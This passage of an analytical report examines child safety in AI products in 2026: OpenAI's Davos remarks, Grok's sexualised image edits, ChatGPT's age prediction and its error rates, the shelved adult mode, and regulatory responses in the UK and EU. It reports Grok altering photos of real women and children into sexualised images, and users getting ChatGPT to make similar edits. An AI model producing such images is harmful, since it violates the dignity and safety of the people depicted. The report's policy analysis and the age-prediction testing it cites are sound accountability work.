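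The ban on companion-style bots was the least settled of the four. It was partly in place, since the under-18 experience restricted sexual and romantic roleplay, but Lehane's essay presented "no companion bots for kids" as a policy for politicians to adopt. The California measure would have stopped chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children or encouraging them to withdraw from family and friends, but it had not yet qualified for the ballot. The merged text also dropped a stricter rule from Common Sense Media's original proposal, which would have kept minors off any chatbot capable of erotic talk, a feature OpenAI was planning for adults.

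The prohibition's scope also depends on what counts as a companion. OpenAI did not sell ChatGPT as an artificial friend or girlfriend, so a ban on such products might not cover it. Yet Adam Raine's parents allege that their son, who first used ChatGPT for homework, came to treat it as a confidant. A rule about how chatbots behave towards children would address that situation better than a ban on companion products. Lehane's phrase could mean either. OpenAI's record gave some reason for caution, because its lobbyists had opposed an earlier California bill similar to the ballot measure, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in October 2025.

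None of the four ideas began as a response to Grok's images. OpenAI had announced its plan for age prediction in September 2025, and the parental controls it released that month already reduced romantic roleplay. The Under-18 Principles came a week before the surge of images on X. The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and the FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots are much more likely causes. If the Grok scandal influenced the Davos message, it did so by prompting a journalist to ask about child safety and making readers care more about the answer.

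### Whether the measures addressed what Grok had done

In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Britain's Ofcom had described its concern as a feature that "produces undressed images of people and sexualised images of children." Lehane's measures, by contrast, all apply to people who use a chatbot, which makes them a poor answer to the Grok problem.

An adult sees a schoolgirl's selfie on X and asks Grok to put her in a bikini. Had xAI adopted OpenAI's measures, the result would have been as follows:

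- **Age verification** would have confirmed that the man was an adult and let him continue.
- **Under-18 models** would not have applied to him, because the rules depend on the age of the person making the request.
- **Parental controls** would have let the girl's parents restrict her own account, which he was not using.
- **A ban on companion-style bots for children** would have been irrelevant, because Grok was acting as an image editor.

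The measures would help somewhat if the person making the image were also a child. A parent who had linked accounts could switch off image generation, and a filter on sexual content might refuse a teenager's request to undress a classmate in a photo. But the girl in the photo would depend on safeguards on that teenager's account, and the teenager could switch to a tool without them.

The list leaves out adult victims, so even perfect protections for children would not have helped the women whose photos Grok altered. Both women and children needed an image tool that would not sexualise a real person, whoever was using it.

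OpenAI's best reply is that Lehane was not giving a complete list, and that it had separate safeguards against CSAM that applied whatever the user's age. After Davos, Reuters found that ChatGPT refused requests for sexualised images of non-consenting people that Grok often carried out. These safeguards and refusals are more relevant to the scandal than anything Lehane listed, so if he was answering a question about Grok, he left out his company's best evidence.

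The reply is weaker for adults, because rules against CSAM don't protect them. They depend on the model refusing to alter their pictures, and WIRED had reported in December that some people were getting ChatGPT to make such edits. The reply is still a fair defence against the suggestion that OpenAI offered no protection to children depicted in images.

Lehane isn't known to have claimed that his four measures would have stopped Grok. Their mismatch with the scandal became conspicuous because Business Today printed them under a headline about it. ChatGPT was safer than Grok in this respect because of which images each company's tool would generate, but a reader could easily conclude that age checks and parental controls made the difference.

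### OpenAI's launch and the quarrel with Musk

Business Today published its article at 10:52 on Tuesday morning in India, which was still Monday evening in San Francisco. About 14 hours later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had launched age prediction, in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026). Lehane probably knew the launch was coming, which would explain why he spoke of age checks as something the company was introducing.

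The launch partly supported his message within a day, but it also had a purpose that he had not mentioned in his quoted remarks. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to allow adult content. OpenAI wrote that age prediction would help it "treat adults like adults" as well as protect teenagers. Both purposes can be genuine, but a reader of the Business Today article would have learned only about protecting children.

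On the same Tuesday, Musk wrote on X, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." He was responding to a post by the influencer account DogeDesigner about deaths linked to the chatbot, according to Firstpost's *‘Don’t let your loved ones use ChatGPT’* (2026). TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users* (2026) reports that the article Musk shared put the number of deaths at nine.

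Altman replied that Musk sometimes complained that ChatGPT was too restrictive and now said it was too relaxed. He wrote that almost a billion people used it and that some of them might be in "very fragile mental states." He called it "genuinely hard" to protect these users without making the product less useful to everyone else. He also criticized Autopilot, the driver-assistance system made by Musk's company Tesla. More than 50 people had reportedly died in crashes linked to Autopilot, and Altman said that his one ride with it had convinced him it was unsafe to release.

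"I won't even start on some of the Grok decisions," Altman added. He didn't say which decisions, but Asianet Newsable took him to mean the surge of non-consensual explicit images and the investigations that followed. Altman thus openly used Grok's record to defend OpenAI's, whereas in Lehane's case the comparison came from Business Today and not from his published remarks.

The exchange is weak evidence about either product. Musk was suing OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit and wanted between $79 billion and $134 billion in damages from it and Microsoft, its largest backer, so he and Altman each had much to gain from damaging the other's reputation. They were also talking about different harms. The deaths were of people who had used ChatGPT, while many of Grok's victims had never asked it for anything. xAI's failure to protect people in photos doesn't excuse any failure by OpenAI to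 protect a suicidal user, or vice versa. Altman's point that the problem is difficult applies much better to conversations with distressed people than to photo editing, because a chatbot may struggle to tell whether a user is in danger, but a request to undress a stranger is usually easy to recognize.

The quarrel may also show why a careful spokesman would avoid attacking Grok. OpenAI faced unresolved lawsuits over the deaths of its users, and any comparison would give Musk a reason to bring them up.

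### What others said in Davos

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, was much blunter than Lehane about children. "What's more important to us, growth or our kids?" he asked on a panel on Tuesday, according to *Billionaire Marc Benioff challenges the AI sector* (Angelo, 2026). Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company Alphabet, was on the same panel. Benioff wanted the United States to reform Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

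Section 230 could matter a great deal in the Grok case, because xAI might argue that the users who requested the images were responsible for them. Angelo suggests that the law could protect companies from liability for AI-generated deepfakes and abuse material. The obvious counterargument is that Grok produced the pictures itself, so they were not just user uploads. But Benioff had criticised Section 230 since 2019, and his example at Davos was that AI models had become "suicide coaches," a remark that Quartz connected with a series of deaths. His speech therefore belongs with the concern about child users that had dominated 2025, rather than with reactions to Grok.

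The clearest statement about Grok came from someone outside the industry, Arancha González Laya, a former foreign minister of Spain and dean of the Paris School of International Affairs. On Wednesday she was on a panel, broadcast by GZERO Media (2026), with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak. In a clip GZERO Media released later, she said that Grok "allows anyone to sexualize your children," and that governments should start with the harms they already knew about and set clear barriers against them.

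Her demand addressed the problem more directly than Lehane's list, because "anyone" includes adults with verified ages and "your children" includes those who have never used a chatbot. The barrier she wanted would limit what the product can make. She identified the people who needed protection, though she did not say in the clip how a law should define such images or who should enforce it.

The heads of the leading AI companies were mostly arguing about money. According to PPC Land, OpenAI had announced on 16 January that it would put ads in ChatGPT. On Tuesday, Heath asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, about the decision. Hassabis said it was interesting that OpenAI had done this "so early" and suggested that the company might need the revenue. The next day, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, said his company did not have to "monetize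 a billion free users."

Lehane answered both over breakfast with Heath on Thursday. He said that giving people access to AI meant paying for computing power, and that he would gladly discuss advertising with "the biggest online advertising platform in the world," meaning Google. He called Amodei's comments "elitist" and "undemocratic." He compared the week to an election primary in which OpenAI had "front-runner status" and the others were positioning themselves against it.

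Sources presents this as a contest over business models and doesn't quote any of the three men relating it to children. A company that sells advertising earns more when people spend more time with its product, and the FTC had already asked chatbot companies how they made money from engagement. OpenAI's California proposal, made only a week before the company announced that ChatGPT would carry ads, would also have banned advertising aimed at children. Rivals could have used the move into advertising to challenge OpenAI on child safety that week, but they used it to question the company's finances.

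In his Monday interview, Lehane criticised competitors by name or by obvious description, but in his published comments on child safety he did not attack xAI, the one competitor then under investigation over images of children. He may have thought it unnecessary, since journalists were already comparing the two companies in their headlines.

Musk came to Davos for the first time on Thursday and appeared in conversation with Larry Fink, the Forum's interim co-chair and head of the investment company BlackRock. Musk argued that AI, robots and solar power could bring unprecedented abundance, according to the Forum's own account, *Elon Musk at Davos 2026* (Akram, 2026). Heath, who was in the room, found the talk tame and boring.

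Fink did not press Musk about Grok's sexualised images, the news agency AFP noted in *Musk makes Davos debut with promise of robots for all*, published by eNCA. Musk did mention children while promoting his humanoid robots, asking who would not want one "to watch over your kids." On the same day, the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published their estimates of how many sexualised images Grok had posted.

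## Age prediction and the adult mode it was meant to allow, January to March 2026

OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT's users on 20 January 2026, the day after Lehane's interview. It needed the estimates because its other protections for teenagers worked only if it knew that a user was a teenager. It also needed them for adult mode, the option for erotic text that Altman had promised in October. By the end of March, OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely but kept age prediction.

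### How age prediction works

A sign-up form can't catch a 14-year-old who enters a false year of birth. Age prediction looks for such users afterwards, in four steps that OpenAI described at the launch:

1. Software gathers signals about an account: how long it has existed, the times of day when its owner is usually active, patterns in how the owner uses it over time, and the age the owner gave.
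2. A machine learning model combines the signals and estimates whether the account probably belongs to someone under 18.
3. If so, ChatGPT switches the account to the under-18 experience. OpenAI promised to default to the safer version as well when it was not confident about a user's age or had incomplete information.
4. An adult who lands there by mistake can go to the account settings and send a selfie to Persona, the identity-checking company. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT restores full access.

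None of these signals is strong evidence of age on its own, so the model has to combine them. An account that is inactive between nine and three on weekdays, for example, may belong to a pupil or a teacher. OpenAI was still learning which signals improved accuracy when it released the system, and said it would use the rollout to find out.

The January list of signals did not mention conversation topics, but OpenAI introduced it with the word "including," so it may not have been complete. By 12 February, *OpenAI will estimate ChatGPT users' ages from their activity* (Kicevski, 2026) named topics as one of the signals. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists "general topics you talk about." Topics are more private than hours of use, but they are probably a better guide to age, since a user who asks about locker combinations and eighth-grade algebra is likely to be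 in school.

The under-18 experience reduces exposure to roughly the same material as the parental controls filter, and also to depictions of self-harm, unhealthy dieting and body shaming. Age prediction changed who got these protections in January. It doesn't depend on linked accounts, so it could reach teenagers whose parents had never heard of the controls.

OpenAI's estimate of a user's age can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for some time may later be moved to the teenage version. OpenAI then emails them and prompts them to verify their age. In the meantime, they can keep using the account with the restrictions in place. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

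### Persona, privacy and the European rollout

Some adults soon complained that the software had mistaken them for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying subscribers who could no longer discuss mature topics. It suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about teenage subjects made a mistake more likely, but offers no data. Complaints on Reddit show that such errors happened, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

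Many of these users were annoyed that the remedy was to verify their age with a selfie. One called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies," and another threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for one. Others suspected that OpenAI was preparing to identify everyone, using teenagers' safety as an excuse. Biometric Update, a trade publication, pointed out that although the term "age prediction" was new, the appeals process used conventional age verification from a selfie.

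OpenAI says it never sees the selfie or the identity document. Persona handles both and deletes them within seven days of the check, according to the help page. TechRadar reported that Persona passed back only a yes or no, but according to the current help page, OpenAI now receives the user's date of birth or an estimate of their age.

OpenAI's answer addresses the fear that it is building up a collection of faces and passports, though users still have to trust Persona to protect the material for a week and then delete it. It doesn't address a second objection, that the system analyses the behaviour of people who have never appealed and may not know about it. Someone who doesn't want OpenAI to predict their age can verify with Persona instead, but only if their account has that option. Otherwise, OpenAI offers an email address for objections. The main way to avoid the prediction is therefore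 to hand over more direct evidence of age, which is an odd option to offer someone worried about privacy.

Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. With a document, it can read the date of birth and compare the photo with the selfie. With only a selfie, it presumably has to estimate the user's age from their face. A 17-year-old who looks 20 might well pass, and would then be exempt from any further age prediction.

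In the European Union, OpenAI postponed the launch by some weeks "to account for regional requirements," which it did not specify. Kicevski, writing for a gaming website, reported on 12 February that Italian users would have 60 days to complete verification. The help page is consistent with this report. It says that Persona may ask Italians for both a selfie and an identity document, and that users should follow any deadline in a separate notice of required verification. Some Italians may therefore have faced something close to the "age verification" that Lehane had spoken of in Davos, while OpenAI estimated users' ages in most of the world.

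### Missed minors and wrongly flagged adults

Any age-prediction system will miss some minors and wrongly restrict some adults, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose the model scores each account from 0 to 100 for how likely its owner is to be under 18, and ChatGPT restricts every account that scores 50 or more. The system would miss a 16-year-old who scores 35. Lowering the cut-off to 30 would catch her, but it would also restrict a 24-year-old who scores 32. Only better signals or a better model can reduce both errors at once. OpenAI's promise to choose the safer version in doubtful cases amounts to promising a low cut-off, but its announcement gave neither a cut-off nor an error rate.

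There is a good argument for a low cut-off, because a wrongly flagged adult loses only some features and can restore them in a few minutes if willing to send a selfie, whereas a missed minor loses all the protections and has no reason to appeal. Wrongly flagged adults complain on Reddit and cancel subscriptions, but a 15-year-old with the adult version is unlikely to tell OpenAI. The company will therefore hear much more about flagged adults than missed minors, which could push it towards a higher cut-off than safety would justify. Advertising adds to this pressure, because OpenAI now shows no ads to accounts it has classed as under 18.

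The best-known figure on accuracy comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation in March. At one point, the Journal reported, the system was classing about 12% of minors as adults. The newspaper also put the number of ChatGPT users under 18 at around 100 million a week. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* drew the obvious conclusion that millions of minors could have got into erotic chats. If the rate held for all of them, the number would be:

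100 million × 12% = 12 million missed minors

The estimate may not hold. The 12% miss rate describes the system at one point, and OpenAI says it has kept working on accuracy since. More importantly, teenagers who give their real age get the under-18 experience anyway, so an error by the model need not affect them. If 40 million of the 100 million had given their real age, for example, the software would have to find only the other 60 million, and at the same rate it would miss 7.2 million of them.

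But the teenagers who lie may also be harder to detect, because their false age is one of the signals and makes them look like adults. If OpenAI measured the 12% on a group that included honest teenagers, the rate among those who claimed to be adults could be considerably higher. Twelve million is a reasonable indication of the scale of the problem, but it is neither a count nor a strict maximum.

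Later in March, the Financial Times gave a different figure, an error rate of more than 10%, according to Business Today. This may be the same measurement, rounded, or the share of all users the system misclassified. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) uses the second interpretation, stating that roughly one in ten users could end up in the wrong group.

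An overall error rate is a poor measure of child safety. Suppose 100 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are minors. A system that classified everyone as an adult would be wrong about only 11% of users, but it would miss every minor.

OpenAI told both newspapers that its system performed in line with industry standards, and it told the Journal that no such system could be foolproof. Both statements may be true, but whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what the system restricts. Missing one minor in eight might be tolerable for a filter on extreme dieting tips, because that filter previously didn't cover those teenagers at all, but it is much harder to defend when the system controls access to erotica.

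Neither newspaper's figure, as other outlets relayed it, shows how many adults the system wrongly flagged. A hypothetical case shows why even a low rate would be noticeable. Say there are 800 million adult users, the software wrongly flags 5% of them, and it correctly flags 88% of 100 million minors:

- Wrongly flagged adults: 800 million × 5% = 40 million
- Correctly flagged minors: 100 million × 88% = 88 million
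- Adults as a share of all flagged accounts: 40 ÷ (40 + 88) ≈ 31%

Almost a third of the people in the under-18 experience would be adults, although the software had judged 95% of adults correctly. This happens because there are eight times as many adults as minors, so a small percentage of them is still a large number of people. The result is sensitive to the assumed rate:

| Share of adults wrongly flagged (hypothetical) | Wrongly flagged adults | Correctly flagged minors | Adults among flagged accounts |
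|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | 88 million | 8% |
| 5% | 40 million | 88 million | 31% |
| 10% | 80 million | 88 million | 48% |

At 10%, nearly half of the flagged accounts would belong to adults. A company with these numbers would face tens of millions of irritated customers. The fastest way to placate them would be to raise the cut-off, but the company would then miss more minors.

OpenAI does not appear to have published an accuracy figure since. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a new version of the under-18 experience, in which users are placed based on either their stated age or age prediction. It gave no error rate. On the same day, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI was detecting teenagers who had used a false age or were logged out. Logged-out teenagers are an obvious difficulty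 for a system that relies on an account's history.

Torney and Radesky's organisation, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, then tested the age prediction. Its testers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They asked about puberty, summer camps and middle-school homework, and mentioned needing their parents' permission. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, none of the accounts moved to the teenage version, even when testers said outright that they were 13.

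ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, but the account kept its adult settings. The age-prediction system either did not use this information or did not give it enough weight.

A handful of accounts is too few to calculate an error rate comparable to the Journal's 12%. The testers also imitated children in one part of California for a week, and the software might need longer to estimate a user's age. However, OpenAI had promised to use the safer version when it had incomplete information, which seems to cover a recent account whose owner claims to be both 19 and 13. The test is good evidence that a teenager who lies at sign-up can use the adult version for at least several days.

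### The advisers' objection and an executive's dismissal

Adult mode made these errors more serious. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, said in December that she expected the mode to launch in the first quarter of 2026, Reuters reported. The launch depended on age prediction being accurate enough, according to IT Brief UK. OpenAI planned to allow erotic text only, with no explicit images, voice or video. A spokesperson distinguished smut, which ChatGPT would write, from pornography, which it would not produce.

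In January, OpenAI briefed its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on the plan, and all eight members objected. Relations had started badly in October, when Altman announced erotica on X hours after OpenAI introduced the council, without warning its members or his own staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises the Journal's reporting, adds that OpenAI had told the council it intended to go ahead regardless. Keegan describes the members as "furious" in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*.

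The council argued that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to get access. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach."

Better age checks would address only the second of these. A lonely adult who passed the check could still become dependent on an erotic chatbot, so the council would presumably have had reservations even if age prediction had worked perfectly. OpenAI's employees raised similar concerns about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships.

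The number of minors who would have reached the adult mode depends on whether being classified as an adult was enough to unlock it, which OpenAI had left unclear in October. Business Today's summary of the Financial Times report suggests that users would probably have had to verify that they were over 18. In that case, a minor misclassified as an adult would also have had to get past Persona, for instance with an older sibling's help, and the 12 million figure would greatly exaggerate the number at risk. Engadget and The Decoder both apply the 12% directly to erotic chats, which assumes that classification was enough.

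The same month, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules for using its products. She had told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. The Journal reported her dismissal on 10 February. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee on the basis of sex, and denied that her departure was related to concerns she had raised at the company. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false," Futurism reports.

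The two accounts can't both be right about the discrimination, and no public evidence settles the matter. Her opposition came before the dismissal, but that doesn't show it was the cause. Still, someone whose job was to set limits on OpenAI's products clearly thought adult mode was a mistake.

Her objections may have concerned more than access by minors. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) cites the Journal as reporting that she also considered the company's safeguards against child exploitation too weak. Demand Progress is a campaign group and was using the case to argue for state regulation, so its summary may be slanted. But The Decoder also reports that OpenAI was struggling to permit erotica while reliably blocking scenes of child sexual abuse or non-consensual acts. Adult mode therefore posed a risk both to children who might read the material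 and to children it might depict.

### Two delays and an indefinite hold

OpenAI missed its first launch date for adult mode, December 2025, and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the mode again, this time without a new date. The company said it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users," according to Engadget, and that adult mode was still coming. Its explanation was about resources and did not refer to the council or to children.

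The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely, and the company confirmed this on 26 March. People familiar with the project, known internally as "Citron mode," gave the newspaper several reasons.

One problem was technical. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it harder than expected to reverse this in a controlled way. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Another problem was staff opposition. A former senior employee told the newspaper that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family," and said the issue had contributed to their decision to leave.

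Some investors had a more practical objection, asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside." The Next Web suggested that this may have been decisive. The timing makes that plausible, because OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing and had just told investors that lawsuits over users' deaths were among the main risks to its business. The same week, it also closed its video generator, Sora, as part of a retreat from what executives considered side projects. Sora's closure had no obvious connection with age checks, which suggests that OpenAI might have dropped adult mode that spring even with more accurate age checks.

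OpenAI itself gave a different reason. According to The Next Web, it wanted to carry out long-term research on "sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments" before making any decision. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) adds that the company pointed to a lack of hard data on the effects. This reason resembles the first of the council's two arguments, though OpenAI had told the council's members two months earlier that it would proceed. OpenAI's explanation didn't include the second argument, and the company continued to defend itself on the accuracy of age prediction.

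The Grok scandal probably played a small part at most. Business Today says legal challenges over Grok and Meta's products added to the pressure on AI companies, but the reasons insiders gave concerned OpenAI's own staff, investors and technology. The adviser whose remark was quoted most was thinking of suicides among ChatGPT's users. The harm at xAI, which already offered sexual material, came from images of real people, whereas OpenAI was planning private erotic text. Investors may well have had Grok in mind when they worried about reputation, but there is no direct evidence of it.

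Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported that as of early September, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT continued to restrict requests for erotic content. OpenAI has described the project as on hold.

### What this means for Lehane's claim

Lehane called safety "foundational" and child safety "a major priority" in the same month that OpenAI's advisers unanimously opposed adult mode. The published accounts do not give the date of the council's briefing, so he may have spoken before it or not known about it. He would have known that OpenAI was planning erotica for adults, but his published remarks did not mention it.

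A company's priority is easiest to judge when it conflicts with something else the company wants. In January, experts OpenAI had chosen itself warned that children would get access to the adult mode it had promised, and OpenAI decided to continue. That decision is hard to reconcile with safety as a foundation, but it is compatible with child safety as one major priority among several, which is what Lehane literally claimed.

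In OpenAI's defense, it introduced age prediction before adult mode, the product that needed it, and never released adult mode, so no minor whom the system mistook for an adult got erotica that way. OpenAI also kept age prediction after it dropped its plans for adult mode, and expanded the system's role in August. It would have had little reason to do that if the system had been only a means of selling erotica, although it also needed a way to keep ads away from teenagers.

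The March decision is weaker evidence for the child-safety message than it first appears. OpenAI did what the council wanted, but investors, technical trouble and a change of strategy also gave it reasons to do so, and its public explanations did not mention children's access. A firm that cared only about its reputation might have made the same choice.

The error rate the Journal reported also makes Lehane's inaccurate use of "age verification" more significant. At that rate, about one minor in eight would have passed as an adult without anyone asking for proof.

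## What governments and courts did about Grok, January to December 2026

The authorities investigating Grok were mostly concerned with the people in the pictures, whereas age prediction dealt with a chatbot's users. Eleven months after the surge of images, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had decided whether X had broken the law. Meanwhile, the EU passed a ban on AI nudification tools, which began to apply on 2 December 2026.

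### Blocks in Asia and prosecutors in France

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted fastest, and all three had temporarily blocked Grok by 16 January. *Collateral Damage*, Privacy International's May 2026 review of the scandal, mentions the blocks alongside investigations and takedown demands by other governments, including India and Japan. A block works at once because a government doesn't have to wait for evidence about a company's safeguards. But it also cuts off harmless users, and it can't remove images that people have already saved.

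French prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X in early January to include sexual deepfakes. They later suspected that Musk had encouraged the deepfakes controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde article of 21 March cited by the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

Some known facts fit this theory. Musk shared a bikini picture of himself just as the number of images began to rise sharply, and X's head of product celebrated record engagement a few days later. But xAI announced $20 billion in new investment only a week after Musk's post, and a deal that size usually takes longer to negotiate. The theory is still a suspicion rather than a charge, and Musk's tasteless joke does not prove there was a plan.

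### Ofcom's investigation under the Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent it, and remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain how it was complying, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It called X's restrictions of 14 January "a welcome development" but kept the case open.

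Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious continuing breaches, it can also ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from a platform, or to make internet providers block it in the UK.

Ofcom's investigation covers X but not xAI, which the regulator determined on 3 February was outside its jurisdiction in this case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act's application to a chatbot depends on whether it lets users interact, offers search or produces pornographic material. Many chatbots therefore fall partly or wholly outside the Act. This left a large gap, because AI Forensics had found that images from Grok's separate app and website could be far more explicit than those on X.

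In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using Ofcom's own accounts and devices. Its next major step was to narrow the case on 14 October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that accounts without a verified age could open pornography that X was supposed to keep behind an age check, but only under specific conditions. The fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. X corrected it, and Ofcom stopped assessing whether X had met its duties to protect child users from harmful content, without making a finding.

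What remains is X's handling of illegal content, including non-consensual intimate imagery and CSAM, which a tighter age check could not fix.

Ofcom is still gathering evidence. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. In October, Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update by the end of the year. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* that X's promises in May to deal faster with hate and terrorist content are separate from the Grok investigation.

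### The European Commission's case and X's risk reports

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms, including X, to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission opened its Grok case in January. Privacy International says the Commission argued that X may have failed to assess the risks properly before it released Grok's image features in Europe. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December.

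The Commission has other proceedings against X that are separate from the Grok case. On 15 July it approved the company's plan for correcting DSA violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). That approval did not settle the Grok case.

For a forthcoming study, Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk assessment reports under the DSA and found that none mentioned Grok. Based on the legal and technical links between X and Grok, which comes in three versions, she concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and that X should have assessed it in either case. She rejects the argument X might make that Grok was a separate product.

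Anyone can check whether the reports mention Grok, but the legal conclusion is Vergnolle's own, and the Commission or a court could disagree with it. If X's reading were correct, however, a platform could avoid assessing its riskiest feature by treating it as another company's product.

Vergnolle also found that X took a narrow view of protecting minors. The reports dealt mostly with age checks and minors' access to the platform. One described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because X believed its controls were adequate.

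The four measures Lehane listed in Davos had the same limitation, but he was only giving an interview. X's omission was more serious because the law required X to look for such risks and its own chatbot was publishing the images.

Vergnolle adds that Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three members for most of 2025, according to internal documents, while an outside estimate put the chatbot's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. Even if both figures are somewhat inaccurate, a team that small could hardly have reviewed much of what Grok produced.

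Italy's data protection regulator warned in early January that Grok's image edits could seriously violate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and might also be criminal. In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU privacy regulator for X, began investigating whether the company had a lawful basis for using people's data, had built in safeguards and had assessed the impact beforehand. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office also opened an investigation.

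These inquiries concern whether a company may use someone's photo in this way at all. In principle, the answer doesn't depend on how much of the person's body the new image shows. That could matter for the many bikini pictures, because laws on intimate images often don't cover them.

### What the EU ban prohibits

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, did not include a nudification ban. In mid-January 2026, during the Grok controversy, the European Parliament announced that it would seek one, according to Eunews (2026). Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each added a version in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

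The order of events is good evidence that the Grok scandal helped produce the ban. It was probably not the only cause, because the official reasons in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refer to the spread of nudification tools without singling out Grok. But Grok's influence on this law is much easier to trace than any influence it had on OpenAI's age prediction.

The European Commission announced the AI Act's ban on nudification apps on the day it took effect (*AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers two kinds of material, according to the provisions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The first is realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second is child sexual abuse material, as a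 2011 EU directive defines it.

The rules differ for providers, which put an AI system on the market, and deployers, which use one. A provider breaks the law in either of these situations:

- Its system is intended to produce the prohibited material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, and the provider has no adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

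The second situation matters most for a general chatbot such as Grok. Musk's point that Grok generated images only when users asked would be a poor defence under the new rule, because providers must plan for foreseeable misuse. If an ordinary request to undress someone works repeatedly, the result is foreseeable and reproducible.

A provider doesn't have to make misuse impossible, but its safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The European Union's explanation of the rule gives examples such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. If one person defeated a strong filter with an elaborate trick, the provider would not necessarily be in breach, but it would have to respond once it knew.

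Deployers violate the AI Act's ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Other laws, such as criminal law, would therefore normally apply to a teenager who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photo, while the ban could apply to the company that supplied the app.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower.

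The EU regulation also addresses the obstacle to testing that OpenAI had complained about in US law. Its ban allows legitimate testing of whether a system complies, where national law recognises a defence for that testing.

The ban is narrower than its popular name suggests. For realistic images of adults, and for images made without consent, it works roughly like this:

| Image | Covered by the ban? |
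|---|---|
| A real woman's photo, altered to show her naked | Yes |
| The same woman wearing only transparent tape or dental floss | Probably, if intimate parts are visible |
| The same woman in an ordinary bikini | No, unless it exposes intimate parts, which include the buttocks |
| A naked woman who is not an identifiable person | No |

Many of Grok's January images showed people in swimwear or underwear, so the ban would not have covered those images. X's own promise to stop editing real people into revealing clothing was stricter. It is less clear whether the law covers such images of children. The 2011 directive's definition centres on sexually explicit conduct and on showing a child's sexual organs for sexual purposes, so an edit that put a schoolgirl in a bikini might fall outside it, depending on the pose and what the image showed.

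### Enforcement or new law

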